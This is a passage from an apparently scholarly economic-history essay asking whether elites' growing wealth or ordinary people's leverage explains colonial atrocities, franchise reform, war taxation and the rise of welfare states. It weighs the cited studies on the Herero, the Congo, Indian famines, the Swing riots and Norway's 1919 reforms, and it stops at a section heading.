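In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, several European governments needed workers' votes at home while also ruling Africans or Asians who could not vote. If wealth had made the elites in these governments gentler towards everyone, people in the colonies should have benefited too.

| Country | At home | In its colonies |
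|---|---|---|
| Germany | Sickness, accident and old-age insurance for workers, 1883–89 | Genocide of the Herero and Nama, 1904–08 |
| Belgium | Vote for all men over 25, 1893 | Forced rubber collection in the Congo, 1892–1906 |
| Britain | Beveridge Report, the plan for its welfare state, December 1942 | Bengal famine, 1943 |

These pairs hold a country's wealth roughly constant, but colonial subjects differed from European workers in more than their lack of votes. They were distant and foreign, and most Europeans thought them inferior. Tocqueville held that people feel readily only for those like themselves, so he would have expected little sympathy for colonial subjects in any case. The pairs can therefore show that wealth did not make elites gentle towards everyone, but not that leverage was what protected workers at home. Comparing colonised people who had different amounts of leverage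 helps to test that.

### Why conquest became cheaper

Disease kept most European armies out of the African interior until the mid-nineteenth century. Between 1817 and 1836, nearly half of the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year. Quinine then gave Europeans some protection against malaria, steamboats carried their guns up rivers, and factories produced rifles and machine guns that few African armies could match. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops killed about 11,000 men in a morning and lost about 50.

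A government can therefore become less greedy and still conquer more. If a territory is worth 5 to a government but would cost 10 to seize, the government leaves it alone. If industry cuts the cost to 2, the government gains 3 by invading. It still gains 0.5 even if growing wealth has halved the value it puts on the territory.

Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, bought tens of thousands of modern rifles and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence. Europeans had no more sympathy for Ethiopians than for the neighbouring peoples they conquered, so Ethiopia's ability to resist explains the different outcome. In 1935 Italy invaded again, with aircraft and poison gas, and won.

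### Genocide in German South West Africa

German settlers in what is now Namibia wanted the land and cattle of the Herero, who rose against them in January 1904 and killed more than a hundred. After defeating the Herero in August, General Lothar von Trotha's troops drove them into the Omaheke desert and kept them from the waterholes. In October, Trotha announced that his men would shoot any Herero found on German territory, armed or not, and would no longer take in women and children.

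The government in Berlin cancelled the order in December. The army then put the surviving Herero in camps and made them build railways and harbours. It did the same to the Nama, who had rebelled in the south. By the army's own figures, nearly half of the prisoners died. Historians often estimate that between half and four-fifths of the Herero and about half of the Nama died, but these figures are uncertain because nobody had counted either people before the war.

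The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had opposed extermination partly because the colony needed the Herero as herders and labourers, but that need did not save them while the army was in charge. Afterwards, when settlers were short of workers, the government confiscated the survivors' land and cattle and required them to carry passes and work for Europeans.

Some German politicians objected to the war, and in December 1906 the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party refused to approve more money for it. The chancellor called an election and campaigned on the colonies, and the Social Democrats lost nearly half of their seats. All German men over 25 could vote, which gave German workers some protection but did nothing for the Herero.

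### Rubber in the Congo

Leopold II was a constitutional king in Belgium, where parliament widened the vote in 1893 after a general strike. But the Congo Free State was his personal colony from 1885 to 1908, and no parliament limited him there. In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, Lowes and Montero describe how he made it profitable. In 1891 and 1892 he declared all land and raw materials the property of his state. The pneumatic tyre had just created a huge demand for rubber, so he gave private companies the sole right to collect it over large areas called concessions. The largest in the north went to two companies, Abir and Anversoise, in which he was a major shareholder.

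The companies set up posts and counted the men in the surrounding villages. Each man had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks as a tax. The rubber came from wild vines, which became harder to find as collectors used them up. Around the town of Baringa, men spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest.

Each new post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 guarded the villages. The companies recruited them from other regions so that they would be willing to attack the villagers. If a man brought too little rubber, the sentries might whip him, kill him, or hold his family hostage until he made up the quota. They also imprisoned chiefs, including 44 around a single post in July 1902. To prevent waste, soldiers had to produce a human hand for every bullet they used.

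Demand in rich countries had made Congolese labour more valuable, but the workers couldn't go and work elsewhere. The companies used their censuses to control migration, and they punished chiefs when people who had moved away missed their quotas. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts that employers will use more force in these conditions.

Abir and Anversoise destroyed both the rubber vines and the villages, even though Abir had a contract for thirty years and Anversoise one for fifty. In Olson's theory, a stationary bandit with that long to profit should at least have kept the workers alive. But the companies' European agents earned more when they collected more, so they had little reason to think about later harvests. The companies also had reason to take as much as possible while prices were high, because rubber plantations elsewhere would soon break their near monopoly.

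Lowes and Montero compared people on either side of the old concession borders to test whether the concessions did lasting damage. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had hardly explored, so villages just inside and just outside were probably similar before 1892. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people just inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, against an average of about five. They were also about 26 percent less wealthy, and women and children were shorter for their age. Other river basins mostly showed smaller differences, which makes it less likely that geography explains the result. Village chiefs inside the concessions were less likely to be elected and provided fewer public services, while villagers trusted each other more, perhaps because they had learned to manage without their chiefs. The villages outside had also belonged to Leopold's colony, so the comparison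 leaves out any harm his rule did to both sides.

The number of deaths is very uncertain. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate of 10 million between 1880 and 1920, about half of the population. *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel, 2023) cites a reconstruction in which the population fell by 1.89 million, or 19 percent, between 1890 and 1920. Nobody took a reliable census before the rubber years, so each figure depends on a guess about the starting population. Both include the effects of famine and sleeping sickness, which spread more easily among people who had no time to tend their fields.

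Optimists can point to the campaign against Leopold. Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships brought rubber from the Congo and took back mostly guns and ammunition. He founded the Congo Reform Association in 1904, the same year the British government published a report by its consul, Roger Casement, on the atrocities. Most supporters had nothing to gain, although some Liverpool merchants whom the concessions had shut out also helped. In 1908 Belgium's parliament took the colony away from the king.

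But Abir and Anversoise had already left in 1906, after nearly exhausting the wild rubber. The campaign did more to end Leopold's personal rule than to end the rubber quotas, which were becoming unprofitable. The Belgian government supported mission schools and campaigns against sleeping sickness, but it also forced people to grow cotton and other crops.

### Sugar in Java

In 1830 the Dutch government began to make peasants on Java grow crops for export, under the Cultivation System. Villages had to set aside land for sugar and other crops and deliver the harvest at a price the government fixed. At its peak the system supplied over a third of the Dutch government's revenue, and the money later helped compensate slave owners when the Netherlands abolished slavery in its American colonies. Peasants in central Java suffered a severe famine in the late 1840s.

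In a 2020 study of the system's long-run effects, the economists Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken compared places where the Dutch built sugar factories with nearby places that would have suited a factory equally well. The factory sites are now richer and more industrialised, with better roads and more educated residents. Villages that had to grow cane for the factories also have more schools than villages just beyond the factories' reach.

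Sugar production needed mills, roads and railways, which remained useful after the Dutch left, whereas collecting wild rubber needed little except men and guns. An elite that plans to profit from a place for decades may therefore leave something useful behind, as Olson's model implies. But most of the people who gained were descendants of those forced to work. The study compares parts of Java with one another, so it doesn't show how the island would have fared without Dutch rule.

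### Famine relief in British India

The British government in India taxed peasants and also decided whether to feed them when the rains failed. When drought struck Bihar in 1873, the official Sir Richard Temple imported large amounts of rice and distributed it generously, and few people starved. But *Famine Prevention in India* (Dreze 1988) recounts that officials thought the operation far too expensive. A later commission complained that "life was preserved, but money was spent profusely".

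The rains failed across southern India in 1876. The government of Madras began buying grain, and its superiors in the Government of India objected. In January 1877, according to William Digby's history of the relief effort, *Famine Campaign in Southern India* (1878), a council in the viceroy's tent at Delhi decided to send Temple south. This time he was determined to save money. He cut a man's daily wage on relief works to the price of about a pound of grain, plus a small sum for other needs.

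*Inaccurate Conceptions* (Hall-Matthews, 2008) describes the quarrel that followed between Temple and W. R. Cornish, an army surgeon who had studied Indian diets and thought the ration too small. By June, Madras had raised the wage again (*A Pound of Rice*, newspaper column). Historians commonly estimate that at least five million people died in the famine.

The same official ran both relief efforts, only three years apart, so the change can't be due to a poorer empire or a different man in charge. But the second drought was much larger. The economic historian Roy notes in *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines* that 1877 was India's driest year between 1871 and 1978. Feeding everyone as generously as in Bihar would have cost many times more. Cutting the ration was still a choice, though, and Madras soon reversed it. Poor Law guardians in England were also cutting relief in the 1870s,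 for similar reasons, but an English pauper who was refused money at home could still eat in the workhouse.

In 1880 a Famine Commission proposed standing rules, and each province adopted its own version as a Famine Code. The commission had concluded that the main victims were landless labourers. When drought stopped work in the fields, these labourers lost their wages just as food became expensive, often while merchants elsewhere had grain to sell. In 1861 an official had already called these disasters "rather famines of work than of food".

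Under the codes, officials were to watch for signs of distress and then open public works, such as roads and canals, near people's homes. Anyone who came could earn enough to live on. People too weak to work received food or money. The government believed interfering in the grain trade would do harm, so it relied on merchants to bring in grain once labourers could pay for it.

The hard work was meant to deter people who did not need help, much like the English workhouse test. Officials had also tried making people travel a long way for relief or live in a poorhouse. In the North-Western Provinces in 1877–78, many had died rather than accept help on those terms, and later commissions rejected both methods. Rations had also improved by 1900, when the minister responsible for India told Parliament that an adult's relief wage would buy 1.5 to 2.5 pounds of grain a day (Hansard, 1900).

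Dreze found no agreed explanation of why the British became more serious about preventing famine. Compassion, fear of unrest, the need for tax revenue and embarrassment before the British public are all possible explanations. Indians could not vote the government out, but Hall-Matthews describes how their newspapers used official statistics to hold it to account for its failures.

### Did colonial rule cause the Indian famines?

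The codes did not prevent mass death in 1896–97 or 1899–1900. In *Late Victorian Holocausts*, Mike Davis blamed the famines of this period on imperial policy and a dogmatic faith in free markets. He called the relief camps of 1877 "extermination camps" and reported an annual death rate of 94 percent, projected from one month's deaths. Hall-Matthews thinks Davis was wrong to attribute the government's famine policy to the viceroy, Lord Lytton.

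Sullivan and Hickel estimated how many more Indians died between 1881 and 1920 than would have died at a normal death rate. Their answer depends on which rate they treat as normal.

| Decade | Yearly deaths per 1,000 people | Excess over India's rate in the 1880s | Excess over England's rate in the 16th and 17th centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–90 | 37.2 | – | 27 million |
| 1891–1900 | 44.6 | 21 million | 49 million |
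| 1901–10 | 39.9 | 8 million | 37 million |
| 1911–20 | 44.2 | 21 million | 52 million |
| Total | | 50 million | 165 million |

In the 1890s, for example, 7.4 more people per thousand died each year than in the 1880s. In a population of about 285 million, that makes 21 million extra deaths over ten years. The smaller total is easier to defend, because the larger one assumes that India would otherwise have had the death rate of early modern England, which had a different climate and different diseases. Both totals include deaths from causes other than famine. The last decade includes the influenza pandemic of 1918, which may account for most of its excess deaths. *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?* (Burgess and Donaldson, 2009) cites a range of 15 to 30 million famine deaths between 1875 and 1919.

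Roy rejects the claim that colonial rule caused these deaths. He argues that no comparable records exist for earlier centuries, so nobody can show that famines became more frequent under the British. The worst famines struck the dry Deccan plateau, while population grew in the north under the same rulers. Famines also became rare after 1900, although British rule lasted until 1947. Hickel and Sullivan reply in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule* that over 1.2 million people died in the north in 1877, and that learning from a famine does not clear a government of having caused it.

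The argument continued on the blog Developing Economics. Tamoghna Halder wrote in *Colonialism and the Indian Famines* (2023) that Sullivan and Hickel had made no original claim about what caused famines. Their reply to Roy, however, plainly blames colonial policy. Roy answered in *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023) that the dispute was about how to interpret climatic shocks, not about facts.

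The timing of the decline is a good argument against the view that colonial rule always produced famine, but a weaker one against blaming particular policies, because those policies changed. In *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* (2016), Roy stresses how little the government could do. Its tax revenue was only about 3 percent of national income in 1931, and officials often learned of a failed harvest months late. But he adds that it spent much of its income on the military, so it had some choice about what to fund.

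Roy also cites research showing that food exports fell after bad harvests. But Dreze cites evidence that exports rose greatly during the famines of the 1870s, and the 1880 commission admitted that this had hurt consumers.

Railways probably helped to end the famines. Burgess and Donaldson graded famine severity in each district from 0 to 3 for every year from 1875 to 1919. Poor rains made famine much more likely in a district before it had a railway, but made little difference afterwards. Trains may have helped by carrying relief supplies and migrant workers as well as merchants' grain. Dreze points out that merchants would not have sent food to people with no money, so the public works still mattered. Roy's *Famines in India* (2021) gives much of the credit to better water supplies.

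This is some of the best evidence that growth helped people with little power. The British had also built railways to move troops and exports, so this help did not require the elite to become kinder.

### The Bengal famine of 1943

Less than a year after the Beveridge Report proposed abolishing want in Britain, people were dying of hunger in the streets of Calcutta. Historians usually put the deaths in the Bengal famine at two to three million. Japan's conquest of Burma in 1942 had cut off Burmese rice exports, and the army in India was buying large amounts of food. Food prices rose far beyond what rural labourers could pay.

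The economist Amartya Sen blamed the Bengal famine of 1943 more on hoarding, market failure and government inaction than on a lack of food. Roy reports that the historians Cormac Ó Gráda and Mark Tauger found a more serious shortage than Sen allowed for. Pseudoerasmus (2015), in *Markets famine stop treating Amartya Sen as the last word*, notes that Sen and Ó Gráda still agree that the British responded poorly. The writer Madhusree Mukerjee mainly blames Winston Churchill, while Roy puts more weight on the war, bad information and a divided provincial government.

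A real shortage of grain would have made imports more urgent. In the summer of 1943, the Government of India asked London for half a million tons of grain. The War Cabinet at first offered only a fraction of that amount because it wanted the ships for the war. Britain also depended on imported food, but its government rationed supplies so that everyone could eat.

In Bengal, the authorities arranged cheap food for Calcutta's factory workers and civil servants because they considered them essential to the war, while rural labourers starved. Distance and racial prejudice can't explain this difference, because both groups were Indian and lived under the same government.

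### Kenya and the end of empire

Britain had a health service and votes for all adults when the Mau Mau rebellion broke out in its colony of Kenya in 1952. Most of the rebels were Kikuyu, many of whom had lost land to white settlers. The colonial government put at least 80,000 people in detention camps, most without trial, and moved about a million into guarded villages. Guards beat and tortured detainees to make them confess and work. Officials counted about 11,000 rebels killed. The historian Caroline Elkins suggested that the true death toll might be in the hundreds of thousands, but the demographer John Blacker estimated about 50,000 deaths, half of them young children.

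In March 1959 guards at the Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death, and officials at first blamed the drinking water. In Parliament, the Conservative Enoch Powell argued that Britain could not apply lower standards in Africa than at home. The government soon closed the camps. The army had largely defeated the rebels by 1956, so the detainees had little power to force the closures, and moral objections in Britain were part of the reason for them. But the rebellion had also shown how expensive it would be to keep Kenya under settler rule, and the country became independent in 1963.

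Between 1945 and 1975 nearly all the European colonies became independent, and rich countries have rarely tried to reconquer them since, although their armies are far stronger. Independence is weaker evidence than it looks that rich countries had become less willing to conquer, because resistance had made most of the larger colonies hard to hold. Britain left India in 1947 after mass protests and a naval mutiny, when it was deep in debt, partly to India. The Dutch fought to keep Indonesia until 1949, when the United States threatened to cut off aid. France fought in Algeria for more than seven years while its economy was booming.

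Portugal, the poorest of the colonial powers, kept its colonies longest, which fits the wealth explanation. But it was a dictatorship, so its voters could not end its colonial wars. Army officers who were tired of fighting overthrew the government in 1974, and the colonies became independent soon afterwards.

France gave up West Africa with much less violence. It had made the people there citizens in 1946, and their trade unions began to demand the same wages and family benefits as workers in France. The historian Frederick Cooper argues that French officials let the colonies go partly because of the cost of meeting these demands. After independence in 1960, West African workers were free of French rule but could no longer ask France for equal benefits.

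## Did elites share votes and income because they feared revolt or needed soldiers?

While European governments were conquering Africa, they were also giving more of their own men the vote. This put elites' wealth at risk. Lord Elcho, who opposed electoral reform in Britain in the 1860s, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". If elites accepted that risk out of generosity, the wealth explanation is strong, but if they feared ordinary people or needed them in the army, the better explanation is that ordinary people had leverage.

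### Why a threatened elite might give up power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden widened the vote mainly to prevent revolution. In their model, a poor majority can revolt against a rich elite and take everything, but the fighting destroys part of the output. The poor therefore gain from a revolt if the elite's share of income is larger than the share of output destroyed.

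Suppose an economy produces 100, of which the elite receives 40 and the poor 60. If a revolt destroys 30 percent of output and the poor take what remains, they end up with 70, a gain of 10. If it destroys 50 percent, they end up with 50 and lose 10. As with the tax rate in Olson's model, total output does not matter, so growth that raises all incomes in proportion leaves the temptation to revolt unchanged. Growth that goes mainly to the elite increases it.

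In the first case the elite could try to keep the peace by promising the poor a little more than 10 a year. But a revolt is possible only now and then, perhaps after a lost war or during a slump. Once the threat passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this in advance. The vote makes the promise believable because poor voters can then set taxes themselves, even when they can't revolt.

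How often the danger returns therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the elite can transfer at most 20 a year, because rich people would hide their wealth from heavier taxes, and that people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. Let q be the chance that a revolt is possible in any later year. If the elite pays only in dangerous years, its offer is worth as much to the poor as a steady yearly income of

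60 + 20 × [1 − 0.9 × (1 − q)]

| What the poor receive | Worth to them as a steady yearly income |
|---|---|
| No transfers | 60 |
| Transfers in dangerous years, which come one year in five | 65.6 |
| The proceeds of a revolt | 70 |
| Transfers in dangerous years, which come three years in five | 72.8 |
| The vote, and so transfers every year | 80 |

Transfers are enough to prevent a revolt when the threat is frequent, because the poor can rely on the elite's fear to keep the money coming. If the threat is rare, temporary transfers are worth less to the poor than a revolt, so the elite has to share power or lose everything. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance long before it became a democracy, while Britain and France, where labour was weaker, widened the vote.

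In the model, every revolt succeeds, the poor act together, and nobody can take the vote back. But in 1850 France's parliament took the vote from 2.8 million men who had gained it through a revolution two years earlier. The model also leaves out the possibility that a frightened elite will spend its money on soldiers and police instead.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Before 1832, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Some nearly empty villages sent two members to Parliament, while Manchester and Birmingham sent none. In August 1830, farm workers in Kent began a revolt that spread across southern and eastern England. They burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were replacing their winter labor. People called the revolt the Swing riots, after the mythical Captain Swing, whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers.

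In November a new government took office under Earl Grey, the leader of the Whigs, an aristocratic party that favoured limited reform. Grey told the House of Lords that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His reform bill passed its first important vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. He then called an election, which became a referendum on the bill, and won a solid majority.

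Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots helped him win. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. The typical voter lived in or near a small market town, so he could have seen the fires himself. After adjusting for earlier election results and local conditions, they found that each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies.

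That share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. By this estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 percent. Aidt and Franck call this about half of the increase, but it is closer to two-fifths. Because the unrest spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, they also estimated the effect using the walking time from there to each constituency. This second estimate is about five times as large. Taken literally, it implies that the reformers would have lost around ten points without the riots, which is hard to believe.

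Their other checks make it likely that the riots had at least some effect. The places that later had riots had not been unusually friendly to the Whigs in the 1830 election, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no clear difference. The Whigs did better in counties where courts punished rioters more harshly, so some voters may have rewarded them for crushing the riots, but allowing for this did not weaken the link between the riots and the Whigs' results.

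Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from their voters. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* examines how 466 English members voted in March 1831, when the bill survived by a single vote. A member was 2.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill for every extra 10,000 people who had attended peaceful reform meetings in his county. Rural violence had no effect, perhaps because many members spent the winter in London. Urban violence appeared to matter when tested alone, but not when tested together with meetings and petitions. Self-interest mattered too, as members were more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats.

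Persuasion and threat are less distinct than these results suggest. A peaceful crowd of 100,000 shows politicians what people want, but also how many could join a violent one. In either case, members were responding to pressure from outside Parliament.

The House of Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831 but gave way the next year, after more riots, when the king promised to create enough new lords to pass it. The Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate, but it gave the vote only to men with property of a certain value, and the rioters got nothing. Grey's government had hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher, and farm workers did not get the vote until 1884.

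In 1832 farm workers caused much of the fear of revolt, but middle-class householders got the vote. In the model, the poor both threaten revolt and get the vote. Aidt and Franck suggest that existing voters wanted to satisfy discontented middle-class people who might otherwise have used the rural unrest to start a revolution. If so, an elite can sometimes protect itself by making concessions to the likely leaders of a revolt and leaving everyone else as poor as before.

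### Did parties or public works matter more?

Fear explains Britain's next reform less well. In 1866 the Conservatives under Derby and Disraeli helped defeat a moderate Liberal bill to widen the vote. A year later they passed a more radical bill of their own, which raised the electorate from 1.4 to 2.5 million. Many historians conclude that Disraeli wanted to outdo his rivals.

Acemoglu and Robinson reply that this would have been a poor way to win elections. The act increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the election of 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson give more weight to an economic slump and a riot in London's Hyde Park in July 1866. But politicians can take risks that fail, so the defeat is weak evidence about what Disraeli hoped for.

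Investors also reacted differently to the two reforms. Aidt and Franck report that Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt found that the yield on British government bonds rose before the 1832 act and dropped as soon as it passed, as though investors had feared a revolution and then relaxed. An early draft of Aidt and Franck's *Democratization under the threat of revolution* cites a study which found that the stock market reacted badly to reform in 1867. If investors had believed that the 1867 act saved them from revolution, they should have welcomed it.

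The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed in 2004 that some members of the elite wanted to extend the vote because it would change how politicians won elections. When few people can vote, politicians can win by handing out favours to just over half of them. As the electorate grows, politicians have to give favours to more people, and it becomes cheaper to win by offering something that benefits everyone, such as a sewer.

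For example, suppose a government has £100 to spend and could use it to build a sewer worth £1.50 to each voter. If there are 100 voters, a politician can offer 51 of them £1.96 each and beat a rival who promises the sewer. But a voter who does not know whether he will be among the 51 can expect only about £1. If there are 1,000 voters, the same money gives 501 of them only about 20 pence each, so the sewer wins, and the original 100 voters are better off for having shared the vote.

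This theory may help explain why Victorian politicians became less attached to patronage and British towns built sewers and waterworks. Like the wealth explanation, it involves no threat. But in this theory the elite helps the poor only by paying for things it also wants for itself, so it has no reason to fund a pension for someone else's widow.

Votes for women are better evidence that elites sometimes share power with people who can't overthrow them. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values were probably the main reason British women gained the vote in 1918 and 1928. Suffragettes had bombed railway stations, but they were not about to start a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson add that giving women the vote was unlikely to cause much redistribution from rich to poor, so elites risked little income by being generous.

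### Revolutions in other countries

A riot and a reform may have a common cause, such as a slump or a new political movement. Aidt and Jensen (*Workers of the World, Unite!*, 2011) tried to avoid this problem by looking at revolutions abroad. Danish politics did not cause the French revolution of 1848, but news of the revolution could frighten Denmark's king, who accepted a constitution and a wider vote soon afterwards. Aidt and Jensen studied twelve western European countries between 1820 and 1938, and counted an event as revolutionary only if armed rivals had controlled important parts of a state for at least a month.

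One more revolution elsewhere in Europe raised the share of people entitled to vote by just under two percentage points in the short run. It also roughly doubled the odds that a country would pass a major reform that year. Closer revolutions had a stronger effect. But news from abroad could encourage reformers as well as alarm rulers, and a neighbour's revolution may have made democracy look more normal. The study's evidence that revolutions spread reform is stronger than its evidence that fear was the reason.

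Aidt and Jensen also tested modernisation theory, which holds that countries become democratic as they grow richer, move to towns and send more children to school. None of the three made reform more likely. *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, Aidt and Franck's earlier study of the parliamentary votes of 1831, also found only limited support for the theory. These results count against the view that wealth itself makes elites share power. But all twelve countries in Aidt and Jensen's study did become richer and more democratic, and tests of this kind are better at explaining why a reform came in a particular year than at detecting a slow change over a century.

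The Russian Revolution of 1917 gave elites a new reason to fear revolt. In January 1919 the Bolsheviks invited radical workers' groups from many countries to join the Comintern, an organisation for spreading communist revolution. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen use these invitations to identify the countries where revolution seemed most likely. Those countries then cut working hours more than other countries did and introduced more generous benefits. Their workers still had a shorter working week when the Cold War ended.

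The invitations went to places where labour was already radical and often well organised, so some of these gains may have come from ordinary union strength. Rasmussen and Knutsen therefore also searched Norwegian archives for evidence of what the elite was thinking. Norway had stayed out of the First World War, so its government owed workers nothing for fighting. Its Labour Party joined the Comintern in 1919, and some workers and soldiers formed councils like those in Russia. Employers, police and army officers recorded that they expected a revolution.

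Norway's employers and politicians had fiercely resisted an eight-hour working day, but now they accepted it with little opposition. Parliament also increased sickness and unemployment benefits and gave the vote to people on poor relief. In 1923 a Conservative minister denied that old-age pensions had anything to do with socialism and called them "policy aimed at the preservation of society".

The fear of revolt faded in 1923 and 1924. Reforms already in force survived, but the elite never delivered the ones it had only promised. Acemoglu and Robinson would predict the broken promises, but nearly all adult Norwegians could already vote, so the vote had not been enough to make the promises binding. Benefits people were already receiving seem to have been much harder to take away than benefits they had only been promised.

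### Concessions with repression

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, combined concessions with repression. A law of 1878 banned socialist organisations, meetings and newspapers. In 1881 the emperor told parliament that repression alone would not cure Germany's social troubles and that workers' welfare had to improve. Insurance laws for workers followed between 1883 and 1889. Bismarck hoped that workers with a pension to lose would be loyal to the state that paid it.

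His concession was modest. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions for sickness insurance, and the old-age pension began at 70, an age few of them reached. The concession also failed to win them over. The socialist vote rose from about 440,000 in 1878 to 1.4 million in 1890, the year the ban lapsed. Working men could worry the government by voting in national elections, but they could not replace it, because parliament had no power to dismiss the chancellor.

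British reformers used force too. The Whigs widened the vote in 1832, then required towns to set up police forces in 1835 and allowed counties to do so in 1839, when the Chartists were demanding the vote for all men. When the Chartists held mass rallies in 1848, about 80,000 people volunteered as special constables to keep order. Parliament rejected the Chartists' demands and did not widen the vote again until 1867.

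Police make a revolt more costly. In the earlier example, a government that can raise the cost from 30 to 50 percent of output no longer has to offer the poor anything. Growth can therefore weaken the threat of revolt by funding more police, even if the poor are as angry as before.

### Soldiers and taxes on the rich

A government that needs soldiers has more reason to keep ordinary people alive and willing to fight. In 1806 Napoleon's mass army crushed Prussia, whose soldiers were largely serfs and foreigners. Prussia abolished serfdom the next year and introduced universal conscription in 1814. In 1815, while still at war with Napoleon, its king promised his subjects a constitution, but the danger passed and he never granted one.

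Aidt and Jensen found some support for the idea that wars widened the vote. Using one of two methods, they estimated that a country at war extended the vote by about four percentage points more than it otherwise would have, but they found no clear effect with the other. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, when many of its soldiers would not otherwise have had it.

The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage made a similar argument about taxes in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), using two centuries of tax rates from twenty countries. They found that the large increases in taxes on the rich came with the world wars, mostly in countries that raised mass armies, and that giving the poor the vote was not enough on its own to make governments tax the rich heavily. Britain's top rate of income tax rose from about 8 percent in 1914 to more than 50 percent in 1918, and the American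 rate went from 7 to 77 percent.

Scheve and Stasavage attribute this mainly to an argument about fairness. The state was conscripting poor men while many rich men stayed at home and profited from war contracts, so people demanded that it conscript wealth as well. Governments also had a practical reason to listen, since they needed millions of men to fight and millions of workers to make shells. The tax increases are therefore consistent with both conscience and leverage as explanations, but the appeal to conscience succeeded when the state needed the people making it.

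Military technology determines how many soldiers an army needs. Railways made it possible to move and feed armies of millions. From the 1970s, accurate missiles and bombs let smaller professional forces do more of what mass armies had done. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its top tax rate fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988. This timing fits the theory that elites shared income because they needed soldiers, but doesn't prove it, because slow growth, competition for investment and new economic ideas also encouraged tax cuts.

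An elite may also need soldiers and still give them very little. Russia's tsars conscripted serfs for up to 25 years without freeing the other serfs. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War. In March 1919 the colonial government extended its wartime power to imprison people without trial, and in April its troops killed at least 379 people at a gathering in Amritsar. A reform later that year gave the vote to only a small minority of Indians. Like the need for labour, the need for soldiers protects people mainly when they can refuse to serve or make the government give them something in return.

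### Cold War rivalry

During the Cold War, capitalist governments had to worry that poor people at home and abroad would prefer communism. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in its 1949 reform, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Neither was rich or democratic at the time. Acemoglu and Robinson recount that Taiwan's governor later explained the reform by saying he had feared the communists would exploit unrest in the villages. They add that the reforms left both countries fairly equal, which may have helped their rulers postpone democracy for decades.

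Rivalry with the Soviet Union also helped some people who had little power of their own. In 1952, when most Black Americans in the South could not vote, the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools. It argued partly that racial discrimination gave the Soviets material for propaganda. The court struck down school segregation in 1954, after years of lawsuits by Black families and civil rights lawyers.

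Social spending in rich democracies generally did not fall as a share of national income after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. If governments had kept up benefits mainly out of fear of communism, they should have cut them deeply at that point. By then, however, the pensioners and patients who relied on the spending were a large part of the electorate.

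## Did economic growth or organised labour build the welfare state?

Most of the spending those pensioners and patients relied on began after 1945. Between the world wars, governments in rich countries spent very little on pensions, health care and benefits. By 1980 they spent between an eighth and a quarter of national income on them.

| Public social spending as share of GDP | 1930 | 1960 | 1980 | 2024 |
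|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1% | 13% | 20% | 31% |
| Germany (West Germany in 1960 and 1980) | 5% | 18% | 22% | 28% |
| Sweden | 3% | 11% | 25% | 26% |
| Britain | 2% | 10% | 16% | 23% |
| United States | under 1% | 7% | 13% | 20% |

The first two columns come from Peter Lindert's estimates, which Our World in Data uses in a series going back to 1880. The others come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which published the latest figures in *New Frontiers for Social Policy* (2025). The last British figure is for 2023. Definitions have changed, so small differences mean little.

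William Beveridge, an economist and former civil servant, wrote the plan for the British welfare state. The Beveridge Report of December 1942 proposed a single national insurance scheme. Workers would pay flat weekly contributions, and anyone who fell ill, lost a job or retired would receive a flat benefit without having to prove that they were poor. Beveridge wanted the benefit to cover basic needs, and he assumed that the government would also pay allowances for children, provide health care for everyone and keep unemployment low. Parliament passed laws for family allowances in 1945 and for national insurance and a health service in 1946.

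Economic growth and organised labour both seem to have contributed. Britain could afford far more than in 1834. But the government that commissioned the report also needed millions of people to fight and make weapons. The Labour Party, which trade unions had helped to found, then won the 1945 election and passed most of the laws. To separate the causes, scholars have compared Britain with other countries.

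Those countries built different systems. Quadagno (1987), in *Theories of the Welfare State*, describes how Sweden made a basic pension available to everyone after the war, while West Germany's pension law of 1957 covered the vast majority of its people. The United States was richer than either, but left most help for the poor to the states, many of which kept the old rules of poor relief, including means tests and the duty of relatives to pay.

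### The logic of industrialism

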